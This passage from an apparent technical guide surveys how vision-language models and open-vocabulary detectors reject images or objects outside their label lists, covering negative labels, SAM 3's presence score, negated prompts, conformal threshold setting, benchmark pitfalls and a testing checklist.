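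Zhang and colleagues report improvements over the original detector of 11.4 points on COCO and 25.5 on OpenImages. Ordinary prompt tuning accounts for most of the COCO improvement, with negative labels adding the other 4.0 points, but it accounts for little of the OpenImages improvement. The paper acknowledges that prompt tuning also explains nearly all of the increase in mAP on the known classes, from 69.0 to 72.5.

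The FPR95 of 23.3% on OpenImages also depends on the settings. It was 40.6% with 10 negative labels instead of 20, and 38.2% with 30. It was 33.4% without the random noise that NegAS adds to the negative labels' vectors in training, and 32.2% without restricting the loss to the background. All of these beat the tuned detector's 47.0%, but the paper reports them on the same test sets as the main result. A user with a new label list can't look up the best settings in advance, and should probably expect an FPR95 closer to 35%.

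Poor coverage by the negative labels may again explain why OpenImages is harder than COCO. The average similarity between an unknown class and its nearest negative label was 0.65 for COCO but 0.40 for OpenImages. Twenty labels can't closely match every object in a varied collection. Similarly, a bank of WordNet words detects plants better than textures.

### Pictures as negative examples

Some look-alikes are easier to show than to name. *T-Rex-Omni* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that takes boxes drawn around example objects instead of text. In the paper's example, the user draws a box around a muffin to find other muffins, but the detector may mistake a Chihuahua's face for one. To prevent this, the user can also draw a box around a Chihuahua and mark it as a negative.

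The probability for a region is

probability = σ(P − 0.3 × N),

where P is the region's similarity to the positive example and N its highest similarity to any negative example, both on an unrestricted scale. In an invented case, a Chihuahua's face has P = 1 and N = 4. Its probability falls from 73% without the negative to 45% with it, so a 50% cut-off now rejects it. A real muffin with P = 3 and N = 0.5 barely changes, from 95.3% to 94.5%. The factor of 0.3 came from experiments in which 0.5 and above did worse, presumably because strong subtraction also suppresses correct detections.

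Without further training, this formula raised average precision from 38.8 to 41.8 on COCO and from 37.4 to 40.6 on a subset of LVIS, a dataset with many rare classes. Fine-tuning the model to separate positive and negative examples raised the two figures to 43.6 and 43.0.

However, these benchmark results don't test whether hand-picked negatives help, such as a picture of a Chihuahua when the target is a muffin. The software makes the benchmark negatives automatically by strongly shifting and resizing the box around the positive example. These negatives show a badly framed muffin or the table beside it, so they mostly teach the detector to avoid badly placed boxes. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate hand-picked negatives only in example pictures, where adding Chihuahua examples removed every false detection. Average precision also combines finding, placing and ranking boxes, so it can't show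 how often the detector returns something when the object is absent.

Picture prompts suit a user who has already seen which objects cause errors. They also avoid relying on names like "Velmo" that the text encoder never learned. But the user has to notice each new look-alike before adding a picture of it.

### Scoring presence separately from location

The detectors above score each region mostly by what it contains. But telling whether a region shows a muffin or a dog may depend on the rest of the photo, such as a plate beneath the object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model from Meta, takes a short noun phrase and marks the pixels of every matching object in an image or video. It splits the work into two scores.

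SAM 3 has a component called the presence token, which estimates from the whole image the probability that the named thing is there at all. Each candidate region then gets a score for how well it matches, on the assumption that the thing is present. The final score is the product:

score = P(phrase is present in the image) × P(region matches | phrase is present).

Suppose the phrase is "dog" and the photo shows a wolf. The wolf is by far the best candidate, so its match score might be 0.95. If the presence score is 0.30, the product is about 0.29, and the model rejects the wolf at the standard cut-off of 0.5. The match score no longer has to be low for the model to reject a region, because it is only used to find the most dog-like one.

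One drawback of this design is that a single low presence score suppresses every object in the photo. If ten real dogs each match at 0.95 but the presence score is 0.45, every product is about 0.43 and the model detects no dogs.

SAM 3 takes one phrase at a time, so a user with the labels dog, cat and car runs three independent tests. An object that fails all three is rejected. If an object passes two, the user needs a rule for choosing between the labels.

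Training a presence score requires examples in which the named object is absent. Carion and colleagues had a language model propose hard negatives, which are phrases that don't apply to an image but that SAM 3 is likely to accept. Reviewers checked the proposed masks and looked for matching objects that the masks missed. The reviewers were people at first, and later also AI models trained on those people's decisions. The researchers repeatedly retrained SAM 3 and, as it improved, searched for new phrases that it got wrong.

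They measured the effect with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which summarises yes-or-no answers on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. If half the phrases are present and the model is equally accurate on present and absent phrases, MCC is twice the accuracy minus one, so 91% accuracy gives 0.82. The localisation score in the last column covers only phrases that are present.

| Hard negatives per training image | MCC for presence | Localisation score |
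| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

Under the same simplification, these figures give 72% accuracy with no hard negatives and 84% with 30 per image. The ability to locate objects hardly changed, so nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting absent phrases. The first five negatives per image produced most of the improvement.

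The separate presence score mattered less. In another experiment, adding it raised MCC from 0.77 to 0.82 but lowered the localisation score from 65.4 to 63.4, for a small overall gain. The two experiments used different, shortened training runs, so their absolute figures aren't comparable, but the difference in effect is large. When building a detector, adding examples of absent objects is probably a better first step than changing the architecture.

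On a test set with three annotators per phrase, SAM 3 had an MCC of 0.82, still below the human score of 0.94. Replacing its presence score with a separate AI reviewer's judgement raised MCC to 0.86, so a second model that checks the first can catch some of the remaining errors.

On the same test set, SAM 3 scored 54.1 on a combined measure of presence and location, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier detector and 72.8 for people. Carion and colleagues count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5, to imitate ordinary use. This penalises detectors that work better with a different cut-off, so SAM 3's lead over the earlier detector may be smaller when users tune the cut-off carefully.

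### Searching for objects that are not there

Rejecting absent objects is only useful if the detector can also find them when they are present. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests both abilities by comparing original photos with edited copies that lack an essential part. At its default threshold, the detector OWLv2 mostly avoided reporting the missing parts, but it also failed to find some of them in the originals. Lowering the threshold made it report missing parts, because similar objects became harder to tell apart. YOLOE reported almost no missing parts, so it would have seemed nearly perfect on the edited photos alone, but it found only about 70% of the parts present in the originals, even at a threshold of 0.01.

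The same trade-off appears when a robot searches photos it has taken. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) considers a home robot that has photographed an apartment and is asked to find something, such as dish soap. The robot should return the photo that shows the object or report that the object isn't there. If it returns a wrong photo, it will cross the apartment unnecessarily.

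Their system first retrieves five candidate photos, either by comparing CLIP image vectors with the request or by searching captions that a vision-language model wrote in advance. A selection step then picks one photo or rejects all five. The researchers tested this on eight apartments from ScanNet, a dataset of indoor scans, with 100 requests per apartment. The requested object was absent in 30% of the requests.

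| How the system chooses | False answers when the object is absent | Present objects found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions, best match | 100% | 66.7% |
| Captions, language model reads them | 91.5% | 76.8% |
| Captions, SAM 3 checks the photos | 7.5% | 63.8% |
| Captions, language model with SAM 3's scores | 22.5% | 78.3% |
| CLIP vectors, SAM 3 checks the photos | 16.7% | 58.0% |
| SAM 3 on every photo, no retrieval | 32.4% | 72.5% |

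A method that always returns the best match can't reject anything, so its 100% follows from the design. The language model could reject objects but rarely did. The researchers allowed it to infer objects that a caption leaves out, so a caption that mentions a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner could lead it to answer that dish soap is there. Because it read only captions, its result is weak evidence of how a multimodal model would do if given the five photos directly.

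With SAM 3 as the checker, false answers fell to 7.5%, but the system missed more than a third of the objects that were present. Giving SAM 3's scores to the language model recovered many of those objects, but false answers rose to 22.5%. Which version is better depends on whether a wasted trip or a missed object is worse.

Running SAM 3 on every photo produced more false answers than running it on five, for the same reason that more regions produce more false boxes. If each photo had an independent 0.1% chance of a false detection, the chance of at least one would be 0.5% over five photos and 63% over 1,000. Retrieving five photos first removes most of that risk and cuts the time for a request over 1,000 photos from about five minutes to under two seconds.

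SAM 3's recall dropped by 17 to 19 points on descriptive requests such as "backpack by the couch", while the versions with a language model did about as well on these as on other requests. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, so it cannot handle descriptions of an object's surroundings.

Paul and colleagues then repeated the test on a real robot with 36 requests. Caption search with SAM 3 gave a false answer to one of the 15 requests for absent objects. With so few requests, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 32%. The trial is therefore better evidence that the system runs on modest hardware than of its error rate.

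### Descriptions that contain "not"

A user may want to find something by what it lacks, such as a person without a skateboard. If everyone in the photo has a skateboard, the detector should return no boxes. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *What "Not" to Detect* that detectors often return the same boxes for "person with skateboard" and "person without skateboard". These detectors accept objects that the negated description excludes, and they can't reject the description when nothing fits it.

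The cause is similar to that of CLIP's problem with "a photo of no dog". Negation words make up only 0.04% of the words in Flickr30k, a common caption dataset. Kang and colleagues also found that detectors give little weight to the word "not" when they combine text with image features. The text encoder splits "not lying" into separate tokens, and "lying" outweighs "not".

Their remedy has two parts. They used GPT-4o to write 91,110 captions with correct and incorrect negations for marked objects in photos, and checked which object each caption fitted. They also merged the tokens of a negated phrase into a single vector that gives extra weight to the negation:

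merged vector = (2 × vector of "not" + vector of "lying") / 3.

They then adjusted less than 0.1% of the parameters of Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector. On a benchmark of negated descriptions, its false positive rate fell from 63.2% to 44.1%. A stricter form of average precision, which penalises a detector for drawing the same box for contradictory descriptions, rose from 36.8 to 47.6.

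The new captions seem to account for almost all of the reduction in false positives. In experiments with a smaller set of captions, training without merged tokens lowered the false positive rate to 48.6%, and merging them lowered it only slightly further, to 48.5%. Merging improved the stricter average precision from 41.8 to 44.5. On a second benchmark, D³, the false positive rate fell only from 67.2% to 63.3%, so the improvement depends heavily on the test.

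Even the improved detector is unreliable enough that a user should avoid negated prompts where possible. The user can instead detect people and skateboards with separate prompts, then use ordinary software to keep only the people whose boxes contain no skateboard. However, a skateboard that the detector misses produces a false "person without skateboard", so the detection threshold for skateboards should be lower than in an ordinary search.

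## Choosing the threshold and testing the system

Every rejection rule in the earlier sections compares a score with a threshold, whether the score is for a whole photo or a box around an object. A good threshold depends on the model, the label list and the images the system receives, so a user can't copy one from a paper. Ming and colleagues choose the threshold for the concept matching score (MCM) so that 95% of images from known classes pass, which requires a set of such images.

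### The photos that "zero-shot" rejection still needs

In their survey, Miyai and colleagues call a method zero-shot if it uses no images of the known classes, either in training or in use. The MCM score meets this standard because it needs only the class names. But the names don't determine the threshold a score must reach for an image to be accepted.

Researchers can evaluate a system without choosing a threshold in advance. AUROC needs no threshold, and for FPR95 they find the threshold on the test images from the known classes. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, set theirs this way, at a chosen point on the ROC curve during evaluation. This compares methods fairly at the same acceptance rate, but a user who has only a list of class names can't find that point.

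Guessing the threshold doesn't work well either. With the labels dog, cat and car, MCM gave the invented dog photo a score of 0.358 and the wolf photo 0.348, so a threshold of 0.36 rejects both photos and a threshold of 0.34 accepts both.

### Setting the threshold from a sample

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to collect photos like those the system will receive, label each as known or unknown, and count both kinds of error at several thresholds. The user should then measure the errors again on photos that weren't used to choose the threshold, because the best result on one sample is often partly luck. The sample also covers only the unknown classes the user thought of.

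Photos of known classes are easier to collect, and they are enough to control how many known images the rule rejects. The user scores n of them, sorts the scores, and computes

k = α (n + 1), rounded down,

where α is the share of known images the user is willing to lose. The threshold is the kth lowest score, and the rule rejects every image that scores below it. With 100 photos and α = 5%, the threshold is the fifth lowest score.

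If a new photo of a known class is no different in kind from the other 100, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The rule rejects the photo only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of 5/101, or 4.95%. With fewer than 19 photos, k is zero and the method can't guarantee 5%.

This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from the ranking of past scores. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) gives the general version and notes that the guarantee doesn't require a correct model. The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration photos and the new photo is equally likely. Independent photos from one source meet this condition, but calibration photos from a studio and new photos from a night camera don't.

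A threshold set to reject a given share of known photos can also miss that target when the mix of classes changes. Suppose a threshold rejects 1% of dog photos, 2% of cat photos and 12% of car photos. On a calibration set with equal numbers of each, it rejects 5% of known photos. If 80% of the photos in use show cars and the rest are split evenly between dogs and cats, it rejects 9.9%.

Exchangeability can also fail if the user trains on the calibration photos. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) warns that adjusting the classifier with these photos can make their scores unrepresentative of the scores new photos will get. Someone who tunes prompts on 16 photos per class therefore needs other photos to set the threshold.

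The 5% is also an average over many possible calibration samples, and the rate from one small sample can be far from it. The table assumes independent photos and no tied scores.

| Calibration photos | Threshold | Known images rejected, on average | Range for nine samples out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | lowest score | 5% | 0.3% to 15% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 5% | 2% to 9% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 5% | 4% to 6% |

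The guarantee doesn't limit how many unknown images the rule accepts. A random score would satisfy it while rejecting 5% of known images and 5% of unknown ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which uses the same technique in robotics, states that its guarantee applies only to in-distribution data.

The user can instead calibrate on images the system should reject. Luo and colleagues set their recognition thresholds for OODConceptBench this way. Their guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so it covers only images like the digits, pets and small everyday pictures in their reference set. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything missing from a label list, so no calibration set gives the same guarantee for unknown images in general.

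### Estimating the threshold from incoming images

A system can also set its threshold without labels by looking for a gap in its recent scores. This method assumes that the scores of known images form one cluster and those of unknown images form a lower one. Like CoEvo, *TTL* (2026) places the threshold so that each cluster is as compact as possible.

Suppose the last seven photos had highest similarities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.29, 0.28, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20. Each possible cut splits these scores into two groups, and the system adds up the squared distance from each score to its group's average. A cut between 0.28 and 0.22 gives a total of 0.0007, and a cut between 0.29 and 0.28 gives 0.0041. The system chooses the cut with the smallest total, so it puts the threshold between 0.28 and 0.22.

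*Efficient Open Set Single Image Test Time Adaptation of Vision Language Models* (2024) keeps a bank of the most recent scores, so the threshold can adjust as the images change. *Noisy Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the last 512 scores. *CLIPTTA* (2025) instead learns a threshold on the MCM score while adapting the model on batches that contain both known and unknown images.

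A bank of 512 scores is small if unknown images are rare. If 1% of images are unknown, the bank will contain about five of them. If 0.1% are, it will contain none about 60% of the time. When it contains none, the threshold falls among the scores of known images, and the rule rejects the known images that score below it, as can happen with CoEvo.

| Way to set the threshold | What the user needs | What it controls | When it fails |
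| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled sample of both kinds | Known and unknown photos | Both errors, as measured on the sample | New kinds of unknown image arrive |
| Quantile of known scores | At least 19 known photos for a 5% target | The share of known images rejected | Images in use differ from the sample |
| Recent scores | A steady mix of known and unknown images | Neither error directly | Nearly all images are of one kind |

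For most users the quantile is the best starting point, because it needs few photos and gives one clear guarantee. Recent scores are more useful for checking whether the threshold is out of date.

### Resetting the threshold when the label list changes

The earlier husky example showed that adding one label can push every MCM score below the old threshold, and removing labels can push every score above it. Miyai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0178 with 60 labels. With 56 labels, that threshold would accept every image, because the lowest possible MCM score would be 1/56, or about 0.01786.

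An image's highest raw cosine similarity tends to rise as the list of phrases gets longer. While building their benchmark, Luo and colleagues computed a threshold from 5,000 handwritten digits, using each digit's highest similarity to a set of concept phrases. The threshold averaged 0.274 with 20 phrases and 0.303 with 200. A user who set a raw cut-off for a short list and kept it after making the list ten times longer would probably accept many more unknown images.

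Adding labels to the known list tends to make an existing MCM threshold too strict and an existing cosine threshold too lenient. It also changes scores that use negative labels, because a new label adds to the known side of the score and may match a word already in the negative-label bank.

Recalculating the threshold takes little compute. An image's vector doesn't depend on the label list, so the user can store the vectors of the calibration photos and compare them with the new text vectors whenever the list changes. If the user adds a class, the calibration set also needs photos of it.

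### Where the unknown test images come from

The choice of unknown images can affect test results more than the choice of method. Lee and colleagues tested the ALIGN model using ImageNet as the known classes and a single scoring method. The model accepted 4.58% of unknown plant photos as known, compared with 60.74% of unknown texture photos.

Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 91.49% for MCM on ImageNet, using unknown images from four other datasets. Miller and colleagues report 79.7% for softmax scores from CLIP in their two-pass test, which removes each image's own class from the list. The table gives their results for all six classifiers, scored by softmax share, or by sigmoid for SigLIP. The share of unknown images accepted is calculated from the published precision and the number of correct answers.

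| Model | Accuracy | Precision at 95% recall | Unknown images accepted at 95% recall | Recall at 95% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 62.1% | 46.2% | 69% | 3.4% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 48.1% | 67% | 8.3% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 46.0% | 71% | 3.4% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 52.8% | 65% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 52.1% | 66% | 2.2% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 54.7% | 62% | 10.5% |

CLIP accepts 69% of the unknown images here, compared with 38% for MCM in the test by Ming and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the unknown classes here are more similar to the known ones. The two-pass test leaves many close matches on the list, such as other dog breeds, whereas ImageNet's labels include few close matches for a photo of a kitchen or a fern. Known and unknown images in the two-pass test also don't differ in style, so a score can't use style to separate them.

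The two papers also used different CLIP models. The 91.49% comes from a large one with 73.3% accuracy, while Miller and colleagues tested one with 62.1%. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. Replacing the large model with a base-size one lowered MCM's AUROC by just 0.7 points, and LanguageBind, which is more accurate than either, reached only 83.9% in the two-pass test. The two papers may also have used different temperatures.

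Miller and colleagues count only correctly labelled known images, which has the opposite effect because it leaves out many of the doubtful ones that a threshold would struggle to keep.

They also found that more accurate classifiers did better at open-set recognition, but much of that comes from the design of the test. Every model makes 50,000 open-set errors, so a more accurate model has a higher ratio of correct answers to errors. If CLIP had given as many correct answers as ImageBind while accepting the same share of unknown images, its precision would have been 51.5%, close to ImageBind's 52.8%.

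A narrower label list doesn't guarantee an easy test. With pet breeds as the known classes, MCM accepted 1.7% of the plants, scenes and textures. Luo and colleagues also used pet breeds, but took the unknowns from their own benchmark, and report an FPR95 of 65.0%. The two results aren't exactly comparable, because the average confidence Luo and colleagues report on pet photos, 0.547, is far too high for MCM at a temperature of 1. Still, a user who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated how many unknowns can be accepted.

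| Source of unknown images | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other public datasets | Easy to obtain | Mostly far unknowns, often in a different style |
| Classes held out from one dataset | Same style as the known images | An average can hide the few hard pairs |
| Two-pass test | Many near unknowns, no style differences | Needs accurate labels, and has no empty or unfamiliar scenes |
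| Photos from the system's own use | The right kinds of image | Somebody has to label them |

### Known classes among the "unknown" images

A test set for rejection can mistakenly include images that the model is right to accept, like the "pastry dough" images mentioned earlier. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD partly because of this problem. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects") in response to the same problem.

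Even a small share of mislabelled images distorts the results. Suppose 100 of a test's 1,000 "unknown" images actually show a known class. A method that accepts 20% of truly unknown images and 95% of known ones will accept 180 of the 900 and 95 of the 100, for a measured FPR95 of 27.5%. A method that accepts only 5% of truly unknown images will have a measured FPR95 of 14%, about half the first method's, although its true rate is a quarter of the first's.

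Checking all 1,000 images would take a long time, but the mistakes are concentrated among the accepted ones. In this example, mistakes make up 10% of the test set and 35% of the accepted images. The user can check the accepted images first, starting with the highest scores.

The known images need checking too, since Kisel and colleagues found that about 4% of the ImageNet validation images they relabelled showed no ImageNet class. A threshold that rejects 5% of such a set may mostly be rejecting these images, and so rejecting fewer real known images than the user intended.

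### Unknown classes the model met in pretraining

CLIP's training data probably included most of the plants, rooms and landscapes that the usual tests treat as unknown. They still count as unknown under the label-list definition, but the results mainly show how well the system rejects things CLIP is familiar with. CLIP has useful vectors for "kitchen" and "fern", so negative labels such as these can catch the photos. Negative labels may do less well with a product that came out after pretraining, or with an animal whose name never appeared beside its picture in the training data.

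A tester can separate the two cases by including the correct name of each unknown class in a longer list of names and checking whether the model picks it. If it does, the model recognises the class, as with the wolf; otherwise, the class belongs with the beetle. Reporting the two groups separately shows whether rejection depends on the model being able to recognise the class.

### What an error rate means for 10,000 images

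MCM had an average FPR95 of 32.58% when 100 ImageNet classes were the known classes and photos from the same four datasets were the unknowns. Suppose a system with these error rates receives 10,000 images, 500 of them unknown.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known images | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| Unknown images | 163 | 337 | 500 |
| Total | 9,188 | 812 | 10,000 |

The rule catches two-thirds of the unknown images, but only 337 of its 812 rejections are correct, or about 41%, so a person reviewing the rejected photos will mostly see listed classes. Only 1.8% of the accepted images are unknown, although some of the 9,025 known ones may still have the wrong label.

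The same error rates give very different results when unknown images are rarer or more common.

| Unknown images in 10,000 | Unknown accepted | Known rejected | Share of rejections that are correct | Share of accepted images that are unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 33 | 495 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 163 | 475 | 41% | 1.8% |
| 2,000 | 652 | 400 | 77% | 7.9% |
| 5,000 | 1,629 | 250 | 93% | 25.5% |

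Whether to use the rule depends on how harmful each type of error is. With 500 unknown images, the rule prevents 337 open-set errors but rejects 475 known images, so it is worthwhile if accepting an unknown image is more than 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a known one. With 100 unknown images, accepting one would have to be more than 7.4 times as harmful.

The 95% in FPR95 is only a convention, and a user who knows how serious each kind of error is can often choose a better threshold. The table below gives an invented example of a system's errors at three thresholds, where both kinds of error are equally serious.

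| Threshold | Known images rejected | Unknown images accepted | Errors with 500 unknown in 10,000 | Errors with 5,000 unknown in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.350 | 2% | 61% | 495 | 3,150 |
| 0.353 | 5% | 38% | 665 | 2,150 |
| 0.356 | 14% | 20% | 1,430 | 1,700 |

The lenient threshold makes the fewest errors when unknown images are rare, and the strict one makes the fewest when half the images are unknown. The threshold that accepts 95% of known images is not the best choice in either case.

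Near unknowns further reduce the share of rejections that are correct. If the 500 unknown images were as hard as those in the two-pass test, where CLIP accepted 69%, the rule would reject only about 157 of them, along with the same 475 known images. About a quarter of its rejections would be correct.

Few users know in advance how many unknown images to expect, but the rejection rate gives an estimate. If the rule rejects 5% of known images and 67.4% of unknown ones, then

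share unknown = (rejection rate − 0.05) / (0.674 − 0.05).

A rejection rate of 8.12% implies that 5% of the images are unknown, and a rate of 15% implies 16%. The formula assumes that both error rates have stayed the same. A dirty lens can also raise the rejection rate, so the user should look at some of the rejected photos before concluding that more unknown objects are arriving.

### Noisy images and reworded prompts

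Lee and colleagues used a base-size CLIP model to test how well methods like the neutral prompts in the section on negative labels work when images and text are altered. Two of them had earlier proposed those prompts.

They first applied several kinds of noise and blur, at increasing strength, to both known and unknown images. AUROC stayed largely stable for most of them, but impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, lowered it more at high strength.

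When the prompts for the known classes were reworded with synonyms, paraphrases and different sentence structures, and the neutral prompts were left unchanged, AUROC tended to fall, sometimes by a lot, as the new text vectors moved further from the original ones. The correlation between distance and change in AUROC was about −0.42, so distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation. A user can't predict from the distance alone whether a particular rewording will lower AUROC.

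The original prompts followed settings from earlier papers and had probably been chosen because they worked well. Most changes to a well-chosen prompt will make it worse, so part of the fall comes from starting with good prompts. The result is still a reason to retest a running system after editing its label text.

Lee and colleagues conclude that these methods are robust to image noise but fragile to changes in text. The evidence on noise is weaker for a system with a fixed threshold, because AUROC depends only on how images rank. If blur lowers the dog photo's score from 0.358 to 0.352 and the wolf's from 0.348 to 0.342, the dog still ranks first, but a fixed threshold of 0.353 now rejects both. A user needs to test the effect of noise at the threshold the system will use.

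The experiments also do not establish that small text disturbances, such as typos or deliberate attacks, are especially harmful. The researchers tested this by varying the length and variety of the neutral prompts, and they acknowledge that these changes are not direct attacks.

In another experiment, they used specialised label lists, such as pet breeds or bird species, and added the broad category as a prompt for unknown images. Images of known pets therefore also matched the unknown prompt "a photo of a pet". Rejection became significantly worse on all four lists they tried. A broad term is a false negative label for everything it covers, so the user should remove such terms from any bank of negatives.

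### A checklist

1. Decide which images count as known, including sketches, partial views and photos with several objects, and write the rule down before collecting anything.
2. Collect at least 100 photos of the known classes, and preferably 1,000, from the same source as the images the system will receive. Match the expected mix of classes, and remove photos that show no listed class.
3. Collect unknown photos in separate groups: near unknowns, far unknowns, images with no clear object, and things the model probably can't name. With 100 photos in a group and 33 accepted, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 43%.
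4. Use separate photos for tuning prompts, setting the threshold and final testing. For few-shot methods, repeat the training with different photos. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) averages its few-shot results over three runs.
5. Set the threshold from the known photos with the quantile rule, then adjust it if the costs of the two errors are very unequal.
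6. For each group of unknown photos, record the share accepted. For the known photos, record the share rejected and the accuracy on those that pass.
7. Look at the accepted unknown photos with the highest scores and correct any wrong labels.
8. Multiply the error rates by the number of known and unknown images expected in a typical week, and check that someone can handle that many rejections.
9. Repeat the test with blurred and dark photos and with two or three other wordings of the labels, leaving the threshold unchanged.
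10. Store the image vectors of the calibration photos. Reset the threshold after any change to the label list, the wording, the negative labels, the model or the camera.
11. Once the system is running, track the rejection rate and have a person check a random sample of both accepted and rejected images. Checking only the rejected ones would never reveal a wolf that the system had accepted as a dog.
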